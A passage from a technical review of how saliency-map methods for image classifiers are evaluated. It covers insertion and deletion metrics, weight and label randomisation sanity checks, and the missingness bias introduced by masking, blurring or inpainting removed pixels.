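On ResNet50, filtering left μFidelity unchanged or slightly lower for every gradient method in the table, and RISE had the lowest score, 0.34. Muzellec and colleagues object that μFidelity favours high frequencies. Their control supports this, since the random scatter scored 0.31, close to RISE despite containing no information, while the random blob scored 0.14. But the bias can't explain the whole ranking, because Sobol and HSIC had the highest scores and their maps are also coarse.

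Metrics of this type may also be too noisy to rank methods. Nishankar and colleagues used a similar metric, faithfulness correlation, with a common library's default of 224 removed pixels and 20 random sets per picture. The average scores for all methods and networks were between −0.07 and 0.09, while the scores for single pictures typically varied by about 0.23. A statistical test found no significant difference between the methods ($p = 0.57$). Using more random sets per picture might change this result.

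Results from deletion and insertion also depend on what replaces the removed pixels. When Muzellec and colleagues used random noise instead of their usual zeros, HSIC overtook RISE, by 0.36 to 0.34. Integrated Gradients fell from 0.24 to 0.06, and the benefit of filtering SmoothGrad shrank from 0.14 to 0.03. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) cites an earlier study in which the ranking of six methods changed with the baseline. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) adds that the shape of the removed area can itself reveal information, as when the hole has the outline of a gazelle.

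Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, examined the problem on a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They compared only gradient and attention methods, so their results are evidence about the metric, not about how black-box and gradient methods compare. When they replaced the deleted parts of the scans with very dark values, six methods had deletion scores between 0.346 and 0.358 and a random ranking scored 0.355, so the test barely distinguished any of the methods from chance.

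The scores separated when the test used attention masking, which blocks the chosen patches inside the transformer so that they take no part in the calculation. The random ranking then got 0.512 and the best two methods got 0.336. The same two methods led with every replacement, and although they swapped places, the gaps between them were well within the statistical uncertainty. The choice of replacement therefore had more effect on whether the test could separate the scores than on which method won. Someone with only black-box access can't use attention masking, because it requires changing the model's internal computation.

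The circularity is clearest in methods that openly optimise the metric. Møller and colleagues train a second network, Ra-NEM, to produce maps with high insertion and low deletion scores. Ra-NEM uses the internal representations of the model being explained, and its training requires that model's gradients. Training takes 12 to 16 minutes per model, after which Ra-NEM produces a map in a few milliseconds. It beat RISE on ResNet50, ConvNeXt and ViT (0.506 to 0.336 on ViT) but lost on VGG16. *Learn to Rank* (2026) also trains a network, in this case to rank the parts of an image by importance, and tests it with insertion and deletion.

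A greedy search does something similar with queries alone. It divides the picture into 64 regions and repeatedly adds the region that most raises the output, which is nearly the definition of a good insertion curve. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, improve on it by starting from a good mask instead of an empty picture. Their method, TRACE, works as follows:

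1. Draw 32 random masks that each keep exactly eight regions, and query the model on each.
2. Take the best fifth and raise the probability of the regions that occur in them.
3. Repeat for five rounds and keep the best mask found.
4. Rank the regions in this mask, keep the top ones as a starting point, and let the greedy search add the rest.

With a ResNet-101 on correctly classified photographs, the insertion score was 0.47 for the plain gradient, 0.62 for RISE and 0.84 for the greedy search. TRACE raised the score to 0.85 and cut the number of queries from about 4,100 to 3,700. The starting mask has to be good. In a test on 100 pictures with another model, random starting masks gave slightly worse insertion scores than no starting mask.

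But TRACE searches only for regions that are enough to produce the output, which is what insertion measures. On the same ResNet-101, deletion got worse, rising from 0.130 to 0.142. $F$, the insertion score minus the deletion score, fell from 0.711 to 0.706, so the better start made the result slightly worse by that measure.

A high insertion score means that the top-ranked regions are enough for the model's output when the rest of the picture is replaced in the chosen way. These scores can't show that the model relies on the same regions in the intact picture. Testing that requires cases where the right evidence is known in advance, as well as a check for errors caused by altering the pictures.

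Gu and colleagues also found a reason to doubt that a single ranking exists. When they asked for the best six regions and then for the best four, only 43% of the four were among the top four of the six. Random sampling may account for part of the mismatch. But Møller and colleagues point out that saliency maps rely on the assumption that the best set of $n + 1$ features always contains the best set of $n$. This need not be true in a network where features work in combination, and smoothing cannot fix the problem.

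### What disappears with the noise

A coarse mask can't isolate evidence smaller than its cells. Suppose a RISE user explains a model whose output rises in proportion to the visibility of one pixel. The grid cells are about 37 pixels wide after enlargement, so neighbouring pixels are nearly always visible or hidden together. Even with unlimited queries, the map would show a soft patch about 50 pixels wide at half its peak value. Two decisive pixels 30 pixels apart would merge into one patch. Using more masks reduces the blotches but not this blur, which comes from the shape of the masks.

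Thin structures have the same problem. A crack four pixels wide that runs straight across a grid cell covers about a ninth of it, but the map spreads the crack's score over the whole cell and beyond. Superpixels can follow such a structure if the segmentation separates it from its surroundings. Gu and colleagues warn that their coarse groups of regions can do the opposite and merge parts of an object with fragments of the background.

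Some of the missing detail seems to matter to real networks. In one of Møller and colleagues' examples, Ra-NEM marked the shaft of a hammer and the outline of its head, which suggests that ConvNeXt needed little of the head's interior. In another, it marked only a small part of an animal's eye and the eye's outline, where the smoother methods marked a broad area. These are only two examples, and Ra-NEM's maps also contain errors, but a method restricted to broad patches could not have found such outlines.

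Smoothed gradients have a similar drawback. Sarpong and Commey explain that SmoothGrad, before absolute values are taken, is the exact gradient of a blurred version of the model. It therefore describes a slightly different function. Mehrpanah and colleagues call the resulting mismatch an "explanation gap" and treat smoothness and faithfulness as a trade-off. FORGrad's cut-off of 10 cycles per picture removes stripes narrower than about 11 pixels. If a network bases its decision on a mark two pixels wide, the filtered gradient and the RISE map will both show a clean patch around the mark but not the mark itself.

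## Do black-box maps depend on the model they explain?

An edge detector marks sharp changes of brightness in a picture without using a trained model. Yet the outline it draws from a photograph of a gazelle could easily be mistaken for an explanation of the label "gazelle". In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) noticed that some popular saliency maps closely resembled such outlines. They proposed two tests of whether a map depends on the model at all.

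### The two randomisation tests

The weight test replaces a network's trained weights with random ones and compares the maps before and after. The main version starts at the output layer and randomises one block at a time towards the input. On Inception v3, a photograph classifier, this took 17 steps. A second version randomises a single layer and leaves the others intact.

The label test shuffles the training labels and trains the same architecture on them until it gets more than 95% of the training examples right. The network can only do this by memorising, so its accuracy on new pictures stays at chance. If a method gives similar maps for this network and one trained on the true labels, the maps can't explain what the second network learned about the link between pictures and labels.

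Adebayo and colleagues used four measures of similarity. Two are Spearman rank correlations, which compare the order of the pixel scores, once with their signs and once with absolute values. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the two maps patch by patch. The last measure correlates histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which summarise edge directions in each small area of a map. To calibrate the measures, they compared gradient maps of 50 photographs with random noise, and all four measures were within 0.002 of zero.

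The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map. Their maps did not change, however many layers were randomized. In one example, guided backpropagation produced virtually indistinguishable maps of an X-ray for a network trained to estimate children's bone age and for a copy with completely random weights.

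Integrated Gradients and gradient times input had mixed results. A bird was still recognisable in their maps after several blocks of weights were randomised, and the rank correlation of the absolute values stayed high. The rank correlation of the signed values, however, fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The bird stays visible because both methods multiply a gradient by the input or by its difference from a baseline, and random numbers multiplied by a picture of a bird still look like a noisy picture of a bird. Whether this counts as a failure depends on whether the user relies on the signs of the attributions.

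### Why guided backpropagation redraws the picture

Even the plain gradient can trace edges. Adebayo and colleagues show this with a network that slides one 3-by-3 filter $w$ over the picture, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. Away from the border, the filters of nine units cover each pixel $q$, and the gradient there is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_q} = \sum_{u} a_u\, w(q-u).$$

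The sum runs over the positions $u$ of those nine units. The filter weight that falls on the pixel is $w(q-u)$, and $a_u$ is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. In a uniform area, all nine units are on or off together, so the gradient is the same at every pixel. The gradient changes at edges, where the pattern of active units changes, even if the filter is random.

In a deep network, the signals from the upper layers normally disturb this pattern. Guided backpropagation discards the negative ones. Let $w_u$ be the filter of a first-layer unit $u$, $z_u$ the unit's input and $R_u$ the signal that reaches it from above. The final map is

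$$M = \sum_u \mathbf{1}[z_u > 0]\,\max(R_u, 0)\; w_u.$$

A unit is active where the picture resembles its filter. The map therefore redraws each filter's pattern at the places where it fired, always with a positive weight. If the first layer has no biases, $z_u = w_u \cdot x$, and so

$$M \cdot x = \sum_u \max(R_u, 0)\,\max(z_u, 0) \ge 0.$$

A guided backpropagation map can't turn into a negative of the picture, whatever the upper layers contain. Ordinary backpropagation also subtracts patterns, and which ones depends on the upper layers and the class. Adebayo and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis by Weili Nie and colleagues, which similarly concluded that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs its input.

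Khakzar, Baselizadeh and Navab (2020), in *Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation of Gradients in Gradient-based Saliency Methods*, tested the effect of discarding signs. For each picture, they made one map for a VGG-16 network's most likely class and one for its least likely class. The two maps should differ, but with guided backpropagation their similarity, measured by rank correlation of the HOG summaries, was 0.99. With the plain gradient, which differs only in keeping the negative signals, it was 0.44. Taking absolute values inside Grad-CAM before adding up its feature maps also raised the similarity, from 0.03 to 0.69. The fault therefore comes from discarding signs, and gradient methods that keep them are much less affected.

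### The argument that black-box methods must pass

Sakowicz argues that black-box methods comply with these tests "by principle". They use only the model's confidence scores, so a scrambled model returns wrong scores, which make the map wrong too. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), a thesis on explaining vision models, similarly presents black-box methods as easing the doubts that Adebayo and colleagues raised about gradients.

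A black-box method depends on the model only through its outputs, so two models with identical outputs get the same map, apart from sampling error. The same is true of the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, because a function's derivative depends only on the function. Guided backpropagation lacks this property because its rule refers to units inside the network. This is a good reason to avoid guided backpropagation, but not to prefer black-box methods to ordinary gradients.

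Different models can still get black-box maps that look alike. Suppose Occlusion covers one pixel at a time with black in an image of a white digit on a black background. Covering a black pixel changes nothing, so every background pixel scores exactly zero for any model, and the digit stands out. If the digit fills a fifth of the image and two unrelated models give its pixels independent scores with random signs, the rank correlation between the two maps is 0 when the signs are kept and about 0.98 with absolute values. Adebayo and colleagues found the same gap between signed and absolute-value maps for Integrated Gradients, but Occlusion uses no gradients.

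The problem is more visible in LIME. LIME computes its superpixels from the image alone, and their borders tend to follow the edges of objects. Replacing the model with a random one changes each superpixel's score but not the borders, so the map may still show the outline of the gazelle.

RISE has no such borders, but its masks leave traces of their own. Write $v_i$ for the average visibility of pixel $i$ over all the masks used and $\bar f$ for the model's average output. The RISE score then splits into two parts:

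$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{p}\Big(\bar f\, v_i + \mathrm{cov}(f, z_i)\Big).$$

Only the covariance depends on how the output responds to pixel $i$. If a scrambled network returns the same output for every masked picture, the covariance is zero and the map shows only how often each pixel happened to be visible. With 4,000 masks that keep half the cells, visibility differs by only about 1% between pixels. But heatmap software usually stretches the values over the full colour range, which turns these small differences into bright blotches. Using the same masks for the trained and the scrambled network will produce similar blotches in both maps. Dividing each pixel's total by its own visibility $v_i$ instead of by $p$ removes the effect.

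Sakowicz shows that if RISE omits its random offsets, the lines of its mask grid remain detectable in the finished map, even with blurred masks. Total Sobol indices are normalized by the variance of the output, so a network whose output hardly varies can get scores as large as those of a trained network. If the output is constant, the indices are undefined.

### The test on Atari agents

Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, ran the weight test on five black-box methods. They believed it was the first such comparison for any kind of model. The agents were neural networks that play Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout by estimating the future reward of every possible action from a picture of the screen. Huber and colleagues used 1,000 game states per game, randomised the layers from the output down, and measured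 similarity by rank correlation, SSIM and HOG. They also compared each map with a sign-flipped version and kept the higher similarity, so that reversing the signs alone didn't count as a change.

Two of the methods were designed for game-playing agents. Noise Sensitivity blurs a small circle of the screen and measures the total change across all the outputs. SARFA measures changes specific to the action the agent chose.

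| Method | Result of the weight test |
|---|---|
| Occlusion | Depends on the learned weights |
| RISE | Depends on the learned weights |
| SARFA | Depends on the learned weights |
| LIME | Depends on them by rank correlation and SSIM, but HOG similarity stays very high |
| Noise Sensitivity | Depends little on the weights of the output layer |

Huber and colleagues rate the first three methods as roughly equal to the best gradient methods in the 2018 tests. They attribute LIME's high HOG similarity to the fixed superpixel borders. This explanation is probably right, because the two measures that focus less on edges showed a change.

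Noise Sensitivity depended least on the output layer, although it is a black-box method like the others. To find out why, Huber and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time. Covering the circles with black instead of blurring them made little difference, but measuring only the chosen action, as Occlusion does, made the method depend much more on the weights.

The formula explains why. For an original screen $I$ and a blurred one $I'$, the score is half the squared distance between the two lists of outputs. If $h$ and $h'$ are the activations just before the output layer and $W$ contains that layer's weights, the score is

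$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert W(h - h') \rVert^2.$$

If we replace $W$ with independent random weights of mean zero and variance $s^2$, the expected score with $m$ actions is $\tfrac{1}{2} m s^2 \lVert h - h' \rVert^2$. So on average, a random output layer only rescales a map of how strongly blurring each spot disturbs the layer below. If the method instead follows one action $a$, the change is $w_a \cdot (h - h')$, and new weights alter both its size and its sign. Discarding the signs makes the map less dependent on the top of the network, as it does in guided backpropagation.

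This result disproves the claim that black-box methods must pass, at least for the output layer. But it comes from small networks and simple graphics, and the methods may behave differently on photographs.

### Object detectors and faces

Sakowicz cites D-RISE, the version of RISE for object detectors, as experimental confirmation of the argument. Petsiuk and colleagues did run the weight test on it, but they describe the result in one sentence, saying that random weights gave unintelligible maps. *Explanation of Face Recognition via Saliency Maps* (2023) reports a similar check of S-RISE, another method derived from RISE. The check addressed the concern that a heatmap centred on the face would look convincing for any face-recognition model. Loading weights trained for unrelated vision tasks turned the maps into nonsense. Both results favour RISE-type methods, but they rest on visual inspection,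 which Adebayo and colleagues had found unreliable.

A more detailed study of detectors, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2023), tested guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients, each with and without SmoothGrad. All four methods need gradients, so the study includes no black-box method. The researchers judged the maps of 15 detections by six criteria, such as whether the map still resembled an edge detector's output after randomisation, and combined the answers into a score where higher means more sensitive to the weights.

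| Detector | Guided backpropagation | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

Adding SmoothGrad changed none of these scores. The detector mattered more than the method, partly because of differences in architecture. EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLU units, so guided backpropagation has no negative signals to discard and acts like the plain gradient. Faster R-CNN produced checkerboard patterns that persisted when the weights were random. The overall result is unclear because Padmanabhan and colleagues write in their results that all the methods pass the weight test, but in their conclusion that explanations of SSD are insensitive to it. None of the methods failed a label test on sonar images of marine debris.

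If a gradient method can pass a test on one network and nearly fail it on another, good results for RISE or Occlusion on Atari agents may not hold for other architectures either, though this is only indirect evidence about black-box methods.

### Does the task decide the result?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the usual test images make some methods look worse than they are. An MNIST image contains only a handwritten digit. A good map of a trained network will highlight the digit, but a map of a random network may do so as well, because there is nothing else to respond to. Similar maps are therefore weak evidence of a flaw in the method. ImageNet photographs often have the same weakness, since most show one object near the centre.

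They therefore designed tasks in which the right map had to differ from a random network's. In one, they placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. They fine-tuned a network to about 77% accuracy on these pairs. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for this network, but both pictures for a random one. In another task, the network had to name either a digit or a shape drawn beside it, and the maps again marked the right object. Guided backpropagation passed these tests as clearly as the plain gradient did.

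These results are example pictures judged by eye, but they show that guided backpropagation can respond to training. Khakzar and colleagues also used photographs with several objects and found almost no difference between classes, but their experiment changed something different. Yona and Greenfeld retrained the network, which can alter even the early layers so that fewer units respond to the irrelevant object. Khakzar and colleagues kept the network fixed and made maps for another class, which changes only the signal sent back from the top. Guided backpropagation therefore plausibly shows what the lower layers respond to and very little of how the upper layers use it.

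The objection also applies to black-box methods. If an Occlusion map of a random network marks the only object in the picture, Occlusion is not necessarily at fault. Yona and Greenfeld also conclude that, once the task is chosen carefully, the test may be too easy to separate good methods of any kind from bad ones.

### Noise passes the test

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) compare two kinds of evaluation that disagree about guided backpropagation. It does worse than the plain gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients in the weight randomization test, but it clearly beat all three when the team blurred the top-ranked patches of a picture and tracked the fall in the network's output. Muzellec and colleagues' insertion and deletion results for ResNet50 also favor guided backpropagation.

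One reason for the disagreement is that the similarity measures favour noisy maps. For matching patches of two maps $A$ and $B$, SSIM multiplies a comparison of their average values by the factor

$$\frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(A,B) + c}{\mathrm{var}(A) + \mathrm{var}(B) + c},$$

where $c$ is a small constant. Random noise has a covariance of zero on average, which makes this factor very small. A method that ignores the network and returns fresh noise each time would therefore get an excellent result.

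Sampling error can make black-box methods that use random masks seem more sensitive to a network's weights than they are. RISE maps of the same network differ noticeably from run to run, so a moderate fall in correlation after randomising the weights may have nothing to do with the weights. A fair test would first run the method twice on the same network with fresh masks, then check whether randomising the weights lowers the similarity between maps any further.

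Binder and colleagues also point out that randomising weights leaves part of the network's behaviour intact. Many networks have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. When the researchers randomised single layers of a ResNet-34, the class scores before and after were still clearly correlated. Because a black-box map follows the outputs, it should stay similar too.

Strong activations also survive randomization. Suppose random weights combine two groups of units of equal size, one ten times as active as the other. By Binder and colleagues' theorem, the weak group's contribution has only about a 3% chance of exceeding a positive contribution from the strong group. The parts of the image that strongly activate the lower layers will therefore usually remain important when the upper layers are random, and a faithful map should show this.

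The better occlusion results don't fully establish that guided backpropagation depends on the model, though. An accurate outline of the only object in a photograph will often cover the evidence the model uses, so a map that hardly depends on the upper layers may still score well. Yona and Greenfeld's objection to the choice of pictures therefore applies to the occlusion evaluation too. Binder and colleagues accept the basic idea of the weight test but recommend using it only to decide whether randomisation has any effect on a map, not to rank the methods that pass by how much their maps change.

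Researchers were still running the test in 2026, with some adjustments. *Playing the network backward* (2026) randomises all the layers and omits SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' criticism, but keeps the absolute rank correlation and HOG. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) treats the test as a complementary check. Its SplitLRP maps barely changed when the last three feed-forward layers of a VGG16 were randomised, with a HOG similarity of about 0.99. In *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), re-initialising the part of a bird classifier that represents the classes lowered the rank correlation from 1 to 0 and the accuracy from 92% to 1.5%. Reporting the accuracy is useful because it confirms that the randomisation changed the outputs.

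### From dependence to correctness

A saliency map can depend fully on the model and still be wrong. Shifting every map from a good method 50 pixels to the left would not change how much the maps depend on the weights, so they would still pass the test while highlighting the wrong part of the image.

The Atari study by Huber and colleagues provides a less artificial case in its insertion test, which measured how strongly the agent preferred its original action over the alternatives. When random noise filled the hidden parts of the screen, randomly generated maps scored higher than the best of the tested methods on Frostbite (0.40 versus 0.38) and Space Invaders (0.89 versus 0.87). The tested methods included Occlusion, RISE and SARFA, which had all passed the weight test.

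Much of the trouble came from the choice of fill. When Huber and colleagues changed SARFA's fill from black to noise, its score on Frostbite rose to 0.73. But when the insertion test used a black fill, the noise version did about as badly as the random maps.

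## What errors does removing part of the input introduce?

The fill made such a difference in the Atari tests because a convolutional network needs a value for every pixel, even a hidden one, and processes that value like any other part of the picture. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (Agarwal and Nguyen, 2019) gives the example of a freight car that a ResNet-50 classified correctly with a probability of 0.83. Covering part of the car with a grey square lowered the probability to 0.39, while greying out the background and leaving the car visible lowered it to 0.003. Taken at face value, these results would mean that the background is more important than the car.

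No colour is a neutral replacement for the removed part of an image. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, trace the popularity of black to the idea that values near zero have no effect on a simple model. This reasoning fails if the model adds constants to its inputs or if black covers only part of the picture. Many classifiers also first subtract the average colour of the training photographs, so zero means black before this step and medium grey after it.

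Words are easier to leave out, but the remaining text may be unlike anything in the training data. The usual alternative is to replace them with a placeholder, such as the mask token of the language model BERT.

### Inputs outside the training data

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, describe a thought experiment in which BERT is trained to classify single words as positive or negative, and its answers are explained by replacing each word with the mask token. Every masked input is then just the mask token, which was not in the task's training data. Suppose the model gives "superb" a 0.98 probability of being positive and the mask token 0.50. The importance score for "superb" is the difference, 0.48. A second copy, trained from different random starting weights, might give the mask token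 0.90, which would lower the score to 0.08 even though both copies learned the same thing about "superb".

A black-box map made by masking can record the model's responses accurately and still mislead. Readers take the map to show what the model learned to treat as evidence, but Hase and colleagues argue that on unfamiliar inputs the scores also depend on the random starting weights and on settings that the developer chose for other reasons. A more common objection is that nobody can tell whether the output fell because information disappeared or because the input looked strange. Hase and colleagues find this too weak, because for one trained model there is no doubt that the replacement caused the fall.

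### Missingness bias and its formula

Missingness bias, the shift in predictions that comes from the method of removal, got its name from Jain and colleagues. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, measure it by comparing how often the model predicts each class on masked and on clean inputs. If $q_c$ is the share of masked inputs that the model assigns to class $c$, and $p_c$ is the share of clean inputs, the bias is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two:

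$$B = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_c q_c \ln \frac{q_c}{p_c}.$$

Suppose a classifier labels half of the unmasked brain scans healthy, but 90% of the masked ones. The KL divergence of the masked frequencies from the unmasked ones is then $B = 0.9 \ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 \ln(0.1/0.5) \approx 0.37$. If masking doesn't change the frequencies, $B$ is zero.

Jain and colleagues instead tracked the entropy $H(q)$ of the predictions, which is highest when the model predicts all classes equally often. If the clean predictions are spread evenly over $m$ classes, every $p_c$ is $1/m$ and $B = \ln m - H(q)$, so any fall in entropy raises the bias by the same amount.

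Anyone who can query the model can calculate $B$, since it needs only the predicted labels. But it misses errors that cancel out, for example when masking changes as many predictions from tumour to healthy as from healthy to tumour. It also counts only the top class. When a mask hides nearly everything, a sensible two-class model might give every scan a 51% probability of being healthy. If the clean classes are balanced, $B$ would then be $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, the same as for a model that is certain every scan is healthy.

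### Crossword puzzles and flatworms

Jain and colleagues compared a ResNet-50 with a vision transformer of similar size, ViT-S, on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. They divided each photograph into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. To remove a patch, they painted it black for the ResNet and deleted the corresponding token for the transformer. Tokens are the internal pieces into which a transformer divides a picture.

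Blacking out patches of a flatworm photograph led the ResNet to classify it as "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which patches were removed. The transformer still predicted "flatworm" in most cases and "sea slug" once. When half the patches were removed at random from each image in the whole set, the ResNet's predictions shifted towards a few classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. A black-and-white grid resembles a crossword, so the ResNet was probably responding to the pattern of the mask.

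Lost evidence can't explain most of this, because the ResNet soon changed its predictions even when the researchers removed the least salient patches first. They also measured how close each changed prediction was to the original in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. Once a quarter of the picture was black, the ResNet's new predictions were largely unrelated to the photograph, while the transformer's stayed related to it.

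The bias also appeared in an Inception network, a VGG-16 and a ResNet trained to resist adversarial attacks. It persisted when the removed regions were filled with the average colour or random colours, and when superpixels were removed instead of patches, though it was weaker with very large patches. Agarwal and Nguyen had already seen the same bias in LIME's samples. A ResNet-50 assigned about 20.5% of 100,000 partly grey pictures to just three classes: jigsaw puzzle, maze and hen-of-the-wood, a mushroom.

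To test how the fill colour affects saliency maps, Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight colours, made by setting red, green and blue each to zero or full strength, and compared the top-ranked patches for all 28 pairs of colours. On the ResNet, the maps agreed little more than random ones did. On the transformer, they agreed perfectly, but only because patches were removed by deleting tokens, which involves no colour. That agreement isn't evidence that the maps were right. The eight colours were also more extreme than the mean colours LIME usually uses, which may vary less in their effects.

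The second test removed the top-ranked patches and counted how many predictions changed. It ranked the patches in four ways for each network: by the network's own LIME map, by the map from a copy trained with a different random seed, by the map from the other architecture, and at random. On the ResNet, predictions changed about equally fast under all four rankings, including the random one. On the transformer, they changed fastest under the network's own map, followed by the map from its copy.

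The ResNet's LIME maps may still have some value despite this result, because the test removes patches with the same black fill. If almost any black patch can flip the prediction, even a perfect map can't beat a random one. Jain and colleagues attribute the tie mainly to bias during the evaluation. This test therefore can't be used to confirm that the maps are accurate.

### When the bias changes the ranking

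Some forms of the bias don't change the ranking. If removing any feature lowers the output by the same extra amount, regardless of what the feature shows, every score rises by that amount. In the example of two gazelles and a patch of sky, suppose the extra drop is 0.2 per removed feature. The Shapley values change from 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to 0.7, 0.7 and 0.2, and so do the equal-weight LIME scores. The sky now seems to matter, but each gazelle still scores 0.5 higher than the sky.

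The ranking is less reliable if the penalty depends on where the holes are, or if the output collapses. Agarwal and Nguyen show a collapse with a photograph of a kuvasz, a white dog. The network gave almost every partly grey copy a probability near zero, whichever superpixels were missing, and labelled four of the five copies shown "paper towel". LIME had almost no differences left to fit, and its maps changed with the random seed. When a generative model filled the gaps instead, the probability often stayed high unless the dog's eye was missing, and the maps consistently marked the eye.

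### Dropping tokens

A vision transformer doesn't need a fill because it doesn't need a complete grid. Each token also encodes the position of its patch, and the attention layers accept any number of tokens. Deleting tokens before the first attention layer removes their patches from the calculation, while the remaining patches keep their positions. If a superpixel covers only part of a patch, Jain and colleagues drop the whole token, which removes slightly more of the image than intended.

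Dropping tokens, like attention masking, isn't possible with black-box access, but users still get part of the benefit with a transformer. When Jain and colleagues blacked out patches for both models, the transformer showed much less bias than the ResNet, though more than when they dropped its tokens.

The advantage may not hold for every transformer. In the September 2025 preprint of *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar and colleagues blocked the hidden patches inside a larger model, ViT-B16, which they had trained on chest X-rays. The bias fell only from 0.170 to 0.150, and on brain scans it rose from 0.118 to 0.140.

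### Blur, average colours and noise

Blur avoids hard edges, and Jain and colleagues found that it reduced the ResNet's bias without eliminating it. But it can leave the evidence in place. Agarwal and Nguyen covered the bird in each of 1,000 photographs and checked how often an Inception-v3 network still named the right species:

| What covers the bird | Still classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 92.3% |
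| Blurred copy | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Content from a generative model | 8.9% |
| Random noise | 4.4% |

Across 2,000 photographs, the correct class still had an average probability of 0.32 after the whole image was blurred, compared with 0.001 for a random guess. A saliency map that uses a blurred image as its baseline can therefore explain only part of the prediction. Filling with noise hid the birds best, although noise looks least like a photograph, so a fill that removes the evidence well may still be very unnatural.

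Filling the removed area with an average colour has mixed results. Filling patches with the mean colour of the data set lowered the bias on the chest X-rays from 0.170 to 0.097, but raised it on the brain scans from 0.118 to 0.151. Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026), in *Inpainting Insights*, tried eight rules for choosing LIME's fill colour, including black, the mean of the superpixel and the mean of its neighbours. For a photograph labelled "band-aid", none of the eight made the plaster the most important superpixel. They point out that a fill can resemble what it replaces. However, they relied on the network's gradient to judge that the plaster mattered, so the right answer for this photograph isn't known.

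### Filling the gap with a generative model

An inpainter is a generative model that fills a gap in a picture with plausible content. It runs outside the classifier, so it works with black-box access. Agarwal and Nguyen added one called DeepFill to Occlusion and LIME. Occlusion's grey patch changed the class probability by 0.09 on average when it lay entirely outside the object, and inpainting reduced this to 0.04. With inpainting, LIME's deletion score improved from 0.136 to 0.117, and the share of objects that its maps failed to locate fell from 28.1% to 26.6%. LIME showed no clear gain on a third measure, which is based on classifying a crop of the highlighted region.

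The inpainter worked well when it replaced a bird with background, but when it filled in the background around a bird, it added feathers and beaks to the scene. LIME's random masks often require both kinds of filling at once.

Lindl and colleagues replaced DeepFill with a newer inpainter, LaMa. They measured realism with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares a network's internal activations on real and altered photographs. A lower distance indicates more realistic pictures.

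| Fill used with LIME | Distance from real photographs | Agreement between repeated runs | Seconds per map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean colour | 30.5 | 0.889 | 4.4 |
| DeepFill | 56.5 | 0.723 | 8.7 |
| LaMa | 6.7 | 0.852 | 12.1 |

By this measure, DeepFill's pictures were less natural than flat patches of colour, so it is doubtful that realism explains the earlier gains. Agarwal and Nguyen also found LIME more consistent from run to run with DeepFill, but Lindl and colleagues found it less consistent with either inpainter. They suggest this is because what an inpainter puts in one superpixel depends on which others are missing, whereas a mean-colour fill is always the same.

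LaMa improved LIME's average on the cropping measure from −1.63 to −1.82 across 100 photographs (lower is better). The −1.82 comes from the best of four settings for how far the mask extends beyond the superpixel. Without any extension, LaMa sometimes rebuilt the hidden object from traces at its edge. In one photograph it redrew three rose hips that the mask was meant to remove, and they disappeared only after Lindl and colleagues enlarged the mask.

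Even with a large mask, an inpainter can restore a removed feature that the rest of the picture makes predictable. If most of a gazelle is visible, the inpainter may well redraw a hidden leg. The classifier's output then hardly changes and the leg scores near zero, even if the classifier relies on it. The saliency map therefore depends on both models, and a low score can mean either that the classifier doesn't use a feature or that the inpainter can reconstruct it.

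Filling gaps with realistic content worked badly for text. Hase and colleagues trained BERT and the related model RoBERTa on two tasks, then removed a random 20, 50 or 80% of the words in five ways. They used accuracy as a sign of how familiar the altered texts were to the models. Accuracy was highest when they used the mask token or blocked attention to the removed words. Averaging the predictions over plausible substitute words was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method, possibly because a substitute can add false evidence, such as "dull" where the review said "superb".

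### Training on masked inputs

Masked inputs can be strange to a model that never trained on them, so the developer can include them in training. Jain and colleagues retrained the ResNet with half the patches removed at random. Removing patches then changed far fewer of its predictions, and its LIME maps outperformed the random ones. The training took about 20 hours on four graphics cards. A more serious drawback is that the retrained network is a different model, so its maps may not apply to the original.

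This drawback disappears if the developer trains the deployed model that way from the start. Hase and colleagues added to each training batch a masked copy of every text that kept 5 to 50% of its words. Accuracy fell by an average of 0.7 points on ordinary texts over six data sets, but rose by up to 22.9 points on masked texts. After this training, it hardly mattered how they removed the words. A black-box user can't retrain a model but would benefit if its developer had trained it this way.

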